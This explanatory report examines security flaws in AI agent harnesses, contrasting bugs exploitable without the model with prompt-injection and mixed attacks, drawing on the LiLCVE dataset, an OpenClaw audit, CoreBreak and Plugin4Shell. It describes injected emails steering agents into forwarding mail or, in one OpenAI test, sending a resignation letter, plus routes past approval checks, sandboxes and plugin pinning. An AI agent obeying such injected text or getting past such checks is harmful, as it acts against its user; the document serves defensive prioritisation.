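# Security flaws in the software around AI agents: how reliably they can be exploited and which to fix first

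## The parts of an AI agent and the ways each can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it read files, send mail, browse the web, run programs and take other actions. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. In its coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes Claude, the model, from Claude Code, the harness that supplies file access, permission checks, memory and the loop that links one action to the next.

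Attackers can target either the harness or the model. The harness, like any program, has bugs, and exploiting one tends to work every time its conditions hold. Attackers can also write text that makes the model do what they want, but this works only some of the time. People who build or run agents have limited time for repairs, so they must decide which problems to fix first.

### One request, from prompt to result

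One hypothetical agent is a mail assistant that reads a user's inbox, sends replies, and can run small scripts, for instance to turn an attached spreadsheet into a chart. The user asks it to summarise the morning's mail and chart the sales figures a colleague sent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case to open the inbox. The request is only text that names a tool and its arguments, so the inbox has not been opened yet.

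Next, the permission check code decides whether an action runs, is refused or needs a person's approval. Claude Code checks the rules that deny, then the rules that ask the user, then the rules that allow, and applies the first one that matches. If the request passes the check, the tool runner carries it out and the harness feeds the result back to the model. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, this cycle repeats until the model responds without calling a tool, which can take dozens of tool calls on a complex task. After a refusal, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes essentially the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent.

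Untrusted text enters this loop when a tool returns a result. The mail assistant's inbox holds messages from strangers, and the harness appends them to the same prompt as the user's request. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the item should carry, but no code inside the model enforces that weighting.

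The tool runner is where the assistant uses its authority, sending mail under the user's name and running scripts with the user's access. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, can limit the damage there, though its coverage may be partial. In January 2026, Bolin described Codex's sandbox as applying only to the built-in shell tool. Tools that users connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to outside services, had to enforce their own limits.

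A lot of ordinary code lies between those two points. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this code in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. It identifies three boundaries where the program takes in something it does not control: where user input enters the core, where the core hands work to tools and add-on skills, and where the agent connects to the network. Every stage runs with the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier keeps a flaw in one stage from affecting the rest.

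Their examples show that a well-behaved model is not enough to make an agent safe. A model's refusal has no effect if the parser strips it out, and vetting a skill doesn't help if the loader runs the skill's setup code before the permission check. Zhang and colleagues call such defects "ordinary software faults", but they can do more damage in an agent than in a text editor because the agent has access to the shell, files and stored passwords.

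### The vocabulary of flaws

Security has no single definition of a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a security policy. The CVE Program's *Terminology* is narrower, defining it as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to cause harm. A model that sometimes follows strangers' instructions easily fits CERT/CC's definition, but it fits the CVE Program's only if a statistical tendency counts as a flaw in a component, which people disagree about.

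An exploit is a tool or technique that uses a vulnerability. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. A vendor's published threat model is more specific and sets out which attackers and situations the product should withstand. If a report falls outside that model, the vendor may decline to treat it as a vulnerability.

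Three abbreviations are common in discussions of security flaws. A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in a product. CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness, such as CWE-22, path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads a program outside the folder it should stay in. One CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVEs, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. CVSS is the standard score for technical severity, from 0 to 10, and in its current versions 9.0 and above counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

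### Three attacks on one mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant's harness includes a small network service that lets the user's phone send it scripts to run, and the programmer forgot to check who is sending them. Anyone who can reach that service can run a script on the user's machine. The request never passes through the model. This is a model-independent flaw, meaning that an attacker can exploit it regardless of what the model outputs or whether a model is running at all.

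Now suppose the programmer made no such mistake. A stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the user's recent messages to an outside address. The assistant reads the email while summarising the inbox. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and requests the send-mail tool, which the user has already allowed. The harness then sends the messages, even though all of its code works as the programmer intended.

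Prompt injection is a model-dependent attack in which text that a model reads gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives through an email, web page, file or tool result, and direct when someone types it to the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an example from OpenAI's own tests of the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply.

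A third version needs both failures. The script tool should let scripts write only to one folder, but the code that checks file paths contains an error. A stranger's email persuades the model to ask for a script that writes somewhere else, and the faulty check allows it. The stranger cannot exploit the bug without the model because they cannot call the script tool themselves. Persuading the model would achieve little without the bug, since a correct check would refuse the write. This is a mixed attack, in which the model takes a step for the attacker and a flaw in the harness then allows damage that the model alone could not cause.

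A flaw is model-independent if an attack on it would still work with a model that always refused, or with no model at all. Otherwise, the attack is model-dependent if it would do the same damage even with a bug-free harness, and mixed if it would not.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published version of this test. It separates software vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only by involving a language model from those that are merely in software built around one. In the Transformers library, a widely used toolkit for running models, an attacker could craft a model file that ran code as the program loaded it, so the exploit needed no model output. In Langroid, a framework for building agents, the attacker had to induce the agent to write a malicious expression, which the surrounding program then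 evaluated. Because the paper classifies software flaws, it mostly leaves out attacks that don't need one, such as the forwarded inbox.

The test classifies some attacks as mixed even though the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to do anything unusual. Suppose an attachment's name is crafted so that saving it writes a file to the wrong place. The user asks the assistant to save the attachment, and the model requests exactly that. The attack counts as mixed because a model that refused everything would stop it, but the model only has to do its normal job, which it will do nearly every time. Mixed attacks can therefore be almost as reliable as model-independent ones, or as unreliable as any prompt injection, depending on how unusual a step the attacker needs from the model.

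### Reliability, severity, reachability and fixability

An attack that works every time is not necessarily serious, easy for anyone to carry out or likely to happen, though people tend to assume it is all three.

Reliability is the chance that an attack works on a given attempt when its stated conditions hold. Whether an attack works in practice depends heavily on those conditions. An attack on the mail assistant's unguarded network service works every time, but only for a caller who can reach the service.

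Reachability describes who can reach a part of the agent. If a service accepts connections only from the user's own machine, an attacker must already have access to that machine. An attack by email is open to anyone who knows the address.

The severity of an attack, meaning how much damage it does, depends largely on what the agent is allowed to access. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a prompt injection that has limited impact on a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

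A low success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a message that fails once will probably fail again against the same model, and repeated failures may alert someone. Still, an attacker who writes to a hundred thousand users does not need a high success rate, and measured rates vary widely with the test.

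Code and model differ most in fixability, meaning whether a patch removes the problem. A programmer can close the hole in the network service by adding a check on the caller. Programmers sometimes get such fixes wrong, and users are slow to install them, but a correct check works for every request, including those nobody has thought of.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to the older attack it resembles. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and the user's input separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. A language model, he says, has no such separation to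 enforce. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and a stranger's email.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer or less harmful, and he allows that it may never go away entirely.

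OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). To defend against it, developers train models to put the user's instructions first, mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart, and run filters that look for attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such defences, concludes that they partly reduce the risk but are not a general solution. Even this reduction is not guaranteed. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

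Code can still help against a model-dependent attack by taking away what the attacker hopes to use. David C cites a simple rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule the mail assistant would lose its send and script tools whenever it read a stranger's email. CaMeL, a more elaborate design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that its security rules hold whatever the model outputs. Both approaches give real guarantees but make the agent less useful. A mail assistant that cannot answer a message it has just read has lost much of its value, whereas users lose nothing when an unguarded network service is removed.

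### Which flaws should come first?

There are strong reasons to fix model-independent flaws first. They can be exploited every time their conditions hold, a patch can remove them permanently, and the patch usually takes little functionality away from the user. Fixing a bug in the harness also stops any mixed attack that relies on it, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

Researchers have also studied code injection and sandbox escape less than prompt injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, counted 36 on prompt injection, 3 on code injection and 2 on sandbox escape. Part of the reason is that many prompt attacks take only one exchange through a model's standard interface to test, while testing a sandbox escape requires a complete agent with realistic tools.

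The argument against fixing the most reliably exploitable flaws first is that reliability is only one of the four properties. A flaw that works every time, but in a service no outsider can reach, may be less urgent than an injection that works one time in fifty against anyone with an email address. If a vendor can patch the first in an afternoon but needs a redesign for the second, it is not obvious that the quick patch should come first. The incidents and disclosures of 2025 and 2026 are numerous enough to test whether model-independent flaws should be fixed first because they work every time, or whether they often deserve priority for some other reason, such as who can reach them and how easily they can be fixed.

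## The LiLCVE dataset: sorting 116 known vulnerabilities by the model's role

Whether to fix model-independent flaws first depends partly on how common they are and how hard they are to repair, compared with flaws that an attacker can reach only through the model. Ma and colleagues' LiLCVE dataset provides evidence on both. They call a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" if an attack on it needs the action of a large language model (LLM), and "LLM-ecosystem" if it is merely in software built around one.

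### From 2,888 records to 116

The researchers began with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding bugs in AI software, and searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in them. Merging duplicates left 2,888 records. Database entries rarely make clear whether a model has to take part in the attack, so five security researchers read the records by hand. They worked out what the attacker controls, traced how it reaches the dangerous operation, and decided whether a model's action was a necessary step. Each labelled the records alone before the group discussed disagreements. They excluded cases with thin evidence from the LLM-in-the-loop class.

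They judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to language models. That left 116, of which 41 were LLM-in-the-loop and 75 were LLM-ecosystem.

The 41 flaws that need a model are about a third of the 116 but only 1.4 per cent of all the records, so the one-third share should not be applied to AI software in general. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which the figure was 11 out of 1,229. The right denominator is unclear because Huntr's list includes general machine-learning libraries that have little to do with agents, and the paper has no precise rule for when a flaw is "related to LLMs" without involving one. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a bug in loading model files belongs with the 75 or the 2,772. The count of 41 is more reliable because it rests on a stricter question.

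In 20 of those 41, the model writes code or an expression that the surrounding program executes. In 7 it writes a database query, and in another 7 it picks a tool or fills in the tool's arguments. Four arise because a program displays the model's output, for instance in a web page, without making it safe, and 3 are bugs in the code that parses the output. Just over half of the 41 have a critical severity score, a larger share than among LLM-ecosystem flaws, though the size of the gap differs between the paper's abstract and its body.

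LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities are model-independent, while LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities make mixed attacks possible. The dataset leaves out attacks that need no software flaw, so it is of little use for comparing model-independent flaws with prompt injection as a whole.

### Two entries with similar damage

CVE-2024-12911 is a flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the program passes it to a SQLite database without checking what the query does. SQLite has a statement that opens another database file, creating it if it doesn't exist. An attacker who gets the model to write that statement can create files on the machine.

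CVE-2024-7034 is a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models. It also lets an attacker write files to places that should be off limits, but the attacker does this with an ordinary request to the program's API, the interface other software uses to call it.

If the model refused everything, the attack on Open WebUI would still work because the request never goes through the model, so this flaw is model-independent. The attack on LlamaIndex would fail because there would be no query. It would also fail if the model complied but the database would not open new files, so this is a mixed attack.

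Ma and colleagues did not measure how reliably either attack works. The model in such a program normally writes SQL, so an attacker who can prompt it directly would probably succeed more often than one who has to hide the request in a document.

A flaw's class can also depend on how an operator deploys the software. CVE-2025-5273 affects mcp-markdownify-server, a tool server that converts files and web pages into a simple text format for agents. The researchers count it as LLM-in-the-loop because the attacker relies on the model to make the harmful tool call. If an operator left the server open to other callers, an attacker could call it directly, and the same bug would be model-independent. Classifying a flaw this way therefore requires knowing who can reach the faulty code without going through the model.

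### What the repair tests found

Ma and colleagues then tested how well AI tools could repair the 116 flaws, running each of five repair tools with four models. Two of the tools handled only the flaws in Python projects. A repair counted only if the program still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions. On average, the 20 combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6 per cent of the LLM-ecosystem ones.

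The gap in repair rates between LLM-in-the-loop flaws and the others varies a lot. OpenHands running GPT-5.2-Codex had the best result on LLM-in-the-loop flaws, repairing 22 of 41 (54 per cent), and did only slightly better on the others, repairing 42 of 75 (56 per cent). With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same tool repaired 41 per cent of LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 60 per cent of the others. All four models tested are now well behind the strongest available, so these rates are probably out of date.

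The researchers also checked whether something other than the model's role could explain the difference. Before any adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for LLM-in-the-loop flaws (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Adjusting for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, barely changed this ratio. Adjusting for all of them together raised it to 0.78, so other differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap. The paper gives no confidence interval for that estimate.

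Human developers' fixes are better evidence because they don't depend on which AI tools were current. The median fix changed 43 lines for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws, and fixes usually changed only one file.

The LlamaIndex case suggests why the work is harder. A repair tool added a filter that rejected queries containing dangerous words, including "attach", so it also blocked harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers instead used a SQLite feature that allows or denies each operation when the database is about to perform it. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a tool cleaned up the model's HTML on one route through the program, but messages in another format took a different route and were not cleaned. The developers instead put the check at the point of display, which every message has to pass.

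Both developer fixes act at the last step before the damage, where the wording of the attacker's request and the model's output no longer matters. The repair tools often did not apply their fixes there. Depending on the tool, 27 to 44 per cent of failed attempts kept the program working but left an attack open, and 11 to 25 per cent stopped the attacks by breaking legitimate behaviour.

The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they measure whether a fix holds once the model has produced something harmful, not how often an attacker could make it do so. For a vendor deciding what to patch, whether the fix holds matters more. The software flaw in a mixed attack may take about three times as much new code to fix as a model-independent flaw, but a check in the right place removes it just as permanently. Permanence is therefore a reason to fix harness bugs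 in general, but a weaker reason to fix the model-independent ones first.

### Sorting by the part of the harness that failed

Zhang and colleagues sorted flaws differently in their audit of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. They started from STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They dropped repudiation, which concerns whether anyone can prove from the logs who did what. They also dropped denial of service as a category, because they were reading source code and overload usually shows only when a program runs. They split tampering in two, because checks on text entering the prompt don't protect the tools and vice versa, which left them with five categories.

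| Category | STRIDE threat | Check that is missing or faulty | Search rules written (Semgrep / CodeQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Whether outside text is safe to put in the prompt or memory | 3 / 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Whether a command, argument or add-on skill is safe to run | 5 / 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Whether an action stays inside its folder or sandbox | 14 / 12 |
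| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Whether a request, log entry or error message is safe to send out | 13 / 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | Spoofing | Whether the caller may use this function | 9 / 4 |

Semgrep and CodeQL are programs that scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The rule counts are the number of patterns the researchers wrote for each category, not the number of flaws that fell into it.

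The flaws came from 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable code in a language the scanners could read. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. Incorrect authorisation was the most common weakness, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30. The audit covered only OpenClaw, although the paper also mentions Nanobot, another local agent, as an example.

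These categories identify where a check belongs, which helps developers assign repairs, but they don't separate flaws by the model's role. A different study sorts 470 OpenClaw advisories along two axes. In one advisory, the harness copied the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt, so an attacker who controlled the name could place instructions where the model gives them great weight. The attack would fail if the model ignored the name or the harness cleaned it. This is a mixed attack in which the harness fails first and the model second, the opposite order from LlamaIndex. In another advisory, the harness wrote a Telegram web address into an error message, where it could leak without the model doing anything.

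The audit also tested how well code scanners could help developers find such bugs before attackers do. The researchers wrote extra rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using older advisories, and tested them on 217 newer ones. With its standard rules, Semgrep found 22 per cent of the newer flaws and CodeQL found 14 per cent. The extra rules raised these rates to 67 and 75 per cent. This measure is lenient, because any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as finding the flaw.

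With its added rules, each scanner raised about 3,500 warnings on OpenClaw's live code. The researchers checked 50 of them, and only 6 matched the weakness that the rule described. The added rules helped Semgrep catch 13 of 15 flaws involving symbolic links (files that point to other files), up from 0. But even with the added rules, neither scanner found more than half of the incomplete blocklists, because nothing in the code shows that an entry is missing. A model-independent flaw may be quick to fix once found, but finding it can take a lot of work.

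### What researchers have studied, and what a count can show

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, the literature review that found few papers on code injection and sandbox escape, sorts attacks by the layer of the agent where they start. It covers 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records in six research databases. It describes 13 types of vulnerability, although one of its tables lists 15 and another 14.

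The perception layer takes in text and other input, and attacks on it include prompt injection. The "brain" layer plans and reasons, and an attacker might corrupt its goals or memory. The action layer runs tools and code, and attacks on it include tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. The interaction layer handles communication with other agents and shared stores of information. Of the papers reviewed, 56 covered perception (66 per cent), 35 the brain (41 per cent), 24 interaction (28 per cent) and 4 action (4.7 per cent), with some papers counted under more than one layer. Attacks were the focus of 47 papers and defences of 12, a ratio of 3.9 to 1.

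Those last two results are less exact than they look. The review's table of vulnerability types cites nine works on the action layer. The review later counts 17 defence papers by including five that deal only with mitigation, which would lower the ratio to 2.8 to 1, still a large imbalance.

This pattern doesn't mean that attacks on perception are the greater danger. The review doesn't claim that they are, and attributes the pattern mostly to convenience. Zhang and colleagues' 30 command-injection advisories came from one product in three and a half months, whereas the review found three papers on code injection, a closely related weakness, in three years. But advisory counts are also biased, since they depend on how hard people look for bugs and whether the maintainers publish them.

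Estimating real risk would require data on how many agents are exposed, how often attackers try, how often they succeed and what they can do afterwards. Neither kind of count includes this data. A count of papers is more useful for showing where defenders have little research to draw on. For example, the review identified no method designed specifically to detect a sandbox escape.

### Weakness types for prompts and for model output

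Most of CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, was written before language models were common, and much of it applies to agents unchanged. A missing check on a file path is CWE-22 whether a person or a model supplied the path. MITRE has since added types for generative AI. CWE-1427 covers programs that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers programs that don't adequately check a model's output.

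One flaw can reasonably have both a conventional and an AI-specific type because the two describe different steps in the attack. In the LlamaIndex case, the program ran a harmful database query, which fits CWE-89 (SQL injection), and it trusted the model's output, which fits CWE-1426. The SQL injection type is useful to someone repairing the database call, while CWE-1426 is useful to someone looking for other places where the program trusts the model.

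Ma and colleagues found that four conventional types, all kinds of injection, account for 65.9 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws. Zhang and colleagues assigned CWE-74, the general type for injection, to their own rule for folder names in the system prompt, although CWE-1427 would fit it more closely. Searching vulnerability records for only the AI-specific types would therefore miss many flaws that involve a model. A label of CWE-94, code injection, doesn't show whether a model is involved, because the code could come from a model or directly from an attacker.

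### Who issues the identifiers

A flaw enters these datasets as a CVE only if a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, assigns it an identifier. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, announced in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) that it had become one. The CSAI Foundation is its AI security arm. Another of its publications, *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, describes this as the ability to issue CVEs directly for AI-specific vulnerabilities, but the announcement limits the initial scope to "vulnerabilities in our software tools". The foundation is organising work on coordinating the disclosure of agent flaws, but the announcement gives no criteria for which of them would qualify for a CVE, so for now it would be wrong to treat the foundation as a general numbering authority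 for agents.

The CVE Program has published scope rules for a different group, AI companies whose models find many vulnerabilities. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a company may not assign a CVE to a product if a numbering authority on the programme's list already covers the supplier. If the product's security policy names another authority, the company must normally work with that one. The company must also tell the supplier that it can choose who assigns the identifier.

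To assign a CVE, the company also needs reproducible evidence, which is easier to supply for a bug that works every time than for an attack that works one time in fifty. It may not assign one if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. If other authorities apply similar standards, CVE records will overrepresent agent flaws that are reachable and can be exploited reliably.

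### Incidents and votes in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, tries to look beyond published vulnerabilities. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026), released in August, draws on thousands of AI security incidents and the views of practitioners, and maps its risks to CWE types. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, even though relatively few of the recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

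The practitioners may be right. An assistant that forwards a mailbox on a stranger's instructions uses a tool it has permission to use, so its logs may show nothing odd and the victim may never report an incident. The practitioners may also be voting for the attack they have read most about, since much of the research concerns it. The ranking alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it would be a poor reason to leave a known vulnerability in the harness unfixed while working on prompt injection.

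## CoreBreak and Plugin4Shell: flaws that need nothing from the model

In August 2026, researchers disclosed CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel that let an attacker run an agent's tools without the model calling them. In September, the security company AIR published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents install add-ons. None of these attacks involves manipulating the model, but they differ greatly in what the attacker must already have and in how a fix reaches the people who need it.

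### CoreBreak: running a tool the model never asked for

Before a harness runs a tool, it has to know that the request really came from the model.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a harness that AWS runs for its customers. A customer's program sends the harness a conversation as a list of messages. A message can contain text or a tool-use block, which is how a model requests a tool. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in a request contained a tool-use block, the harness could run the named tool without calling the model. The harness did not check whether the model had written the block.

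Suppose a company runs the mail assistant this way and instructs the model to send mail only to colleagues. A user who writes their own tool-use block can still send mail to anyone, because the instruction affects only the model and the model never sees the request. The request also bypasses any security controls tied to the model call. A limit in the tool itself would still work, such as a mail server that refuses outside addresses. Developers who rely on the model to enforce their rules are therefore the most exposed.

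Only an authenticated user of the service can exploit the flaw directly. AWS also notes that the damage is limited to the tools the customer has set up.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, which is high but not critical. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the ratings behind the score. An attacker with low privileges can exploit the flaw over a network, and the attack is simple, needs no special conditions and requires no action from a victim. The ratings for harm to confidentiality and integrity are high, but the rating for harm to other systems is "none". That last rating is a poor fit for agents whose tools are meant to change another system, such as a customer database. The score is also the same whether a harness can only look up the weather or can issue refunds.

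AWS fixed the managed service by 31 July, four days before it published the bulletin. If the final message in a request contains a tool-use block from the caller, AWS's servers now reject the block before the request reaches the agent's loop. Customers don't have to install anything. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) puts the estimated probability of exploitation below 1 per cent and shows that the flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. This is unsurprising, because AWS had fixed the managed service before most attackers could read about the flaw.

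trackr.live's *CoreBreak* reports that AWS's fix did not cover developers who had built agents with Strands, AWS's open-source Python toolkit, or who used AgentCore Runtime instead of the managed harness. These developers have to write the check themselves, so the same mistake can remain in their software even when AWS describes its own service as fully fixed.

### An approval for one call, and code already in the sandbox

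Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. A developer can require a person to confirm certain tool calls before they run. Google's code should have verified that the call it was about to run was the one the person had approved, but it did not match the two. If the mail assistant had this flaw, the user could approve sending a chart to a colleague and the harness could run a different call on the strength of that approval. The person may have read the request carefully and made the right decision. (GhostApproval, a separate group of flaws, involves approval prompts that mislead the person.)

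An attacker presumably needs some way to put a message or a tool call into the conversation, so whether they can reach the flaw depends on what the developer's application accepts from outside. Google released the fix in version 2.5.0 of ADK for Python on 16 July. Because ADK is a toolkit and not a managed service, developers have to update their own copies.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, published patched packages on 10 July. Its flaw has the most demanding conditions of the three. According to trackr.live, the software must be running on Linux, an active session must offer the agent at least one tool provided by the host machine, and untrusted code must already be running inside the sandbox.

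A tool provided by the host can do things that code in the sandbox can't. The harness should therefore have checked that a request for such a tool came from the model's turn and not from another program in the sandbox. Without that check, code in the sandbox could use the tool to get around the sandbox's restrictions.

It is hard to say how much protection the third condition gives. An outsider with only a network connection cannot meet it, but sandboxes exist to run code that nobody fully trusts, so it is not very unusual for an attacker to get code into one. The code might come from a malicious software package that a developer installed, in which case the whole attack is model-independent. It might also come from the model, after a poisoned web page led it to download and run something. That attack is mixed, even though Vercel's bug is exactly the same, so anyone classifying this flaw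 needs to say where the attack begins.

### What a reliable flaw is worth to an attacker

Attacks on the CoreBreak flaws should work every time the required conditions hold, because they don't depend on how a model responds. The expected number of victims also depends on how common those conditions are. If *N* organisations run the software, a share *q* of them meet the conditions, and the attack works with probability *p* at those that do, then trying each organisation once gives *N* × *q* × *p* successes on average.

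Suppose 1,000 companies run an agent. A flaw that always works (*p* = 1), but whose conditions hold at only one company in a thousand, gives the attacker one success. A prompt injection that works 2 per cent of the time but can reach every company gives about 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of *q* for the CoreBreak flaws. But a perfectly reliable flaw can still be the smaller problem when few companies meet its conditions.

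The average is more useful to a vendor, which has to consider everyone who uses its product, than to a single company deciding what to patch. That company can often get a definite answer by checking its own configuration. If it lets customers run their own code in a Vercel sandbox with host tools available, it meets all three conditions, so *q* is 1 and the flaw is urgent however rare that setup is elsewhere.

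### LangGraph: from a database query to running code

An attacker may also be able to reach an agent through its saved data. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can save the state of a run, including the conversation so far, and resume it later. Check Point, a security company, reported a chain of flaws in this storage, in which an injection into a database query led to the unsafe loading of stored data. The attacker needed no jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

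The injection can make the database return a record that the attacker controls. Normally this would result in false or stolen data, but it may also let the attacker run code if the program rebuilds complex objects from what it has stored, because some storage formats can cause code to run during the rebuilding. A program that uses such a format must be sure that it wrote the data itself, and the injection means it no longer can be.

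Either of two ordinary checks would break this chain. The program can keep input separate from the query, and the loader can refuse to rebuild anything except plain data such as text and numbers. The loader check protects better, because if a developer fixes only the query, an attacker who finds another way to write to the database can still get code to run. A strict loader stops that however the data arrived, because it acts at the last step before the damage, as the best fixes in Ma and colleagues' dataset did. The query needs fixing as well, since injection alone may expose or alter other people's conversations.

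An outsider can start the chain only if the application built with LangGraph lets outside input influence the vulnerable query. An application that lets customers search their past conversations may be exposed, for example, if it passes their search terms along.

### Plugin4Shell: what pinning promises

Plugins give a coding agent new commands, scripts, instructions and connections to other services. Developers usually find them through a marketplace, a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin. The code is often stored in a repository managed by Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software.

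A Claude Code plugin can do a lot of damage because it runs outside any sandbox and inherits all of the user's permissions (Red Hat, 2026). A user who installs one also accepts everything it triggers, such as a script that contacts an outside server, without approving each step. Installing an unpinned plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

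Pinning is supposed to prevent this. Git identifies each commit, or saved version of a repository, by a 40-character hash that it computes from the contents. Once a reviewer has inspected a commit and the marketplace has recorded its hash, every later installation should produce exactly the code the reviewer saw, even if the plugin's author turns malicious or loses control of the account.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a Git branch can have a name that looks just like a commit's hash, and that Git uses the branch when a name could mean either. Because a repository's owner controls what its branches contain, the agent could install the owner's new code and still report a clean installation at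 the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It fetched the correct commit, but then selected the code to install by a label that the repository's owner could also give to a branch. None of the four agents compared the hash of the installed code with the hash in the catalogue. Constantin describes the fix as a single line that stops the installation if the two hashes don't match.

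The swap doesn't depend on the model, because the harness installs the plugin without the model's involvement. The rest of the attack doesn't depend on the model either if the attacker's version includes a script that the harness runs automatically. If the plugin contains only new written instructions, the model still has to follow them, so an attacker who can choose would have little reason to rely on instructions.

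### Who could use it, and how many people it exposed

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository but does not need to control the marketplace. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways an attacker could control the repository: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes owners.

This is a real barrier, but AIR's earlier research suggests that determined attackers can get past it. Its SkillJacking project found 925 skills (packages of instructions and code for agents) that someone could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. AIR says 134,000 agents were using these skills. The figures cover skills in general, not pinned plugins, so they don't measure how often Plugin4Shell would have worked.

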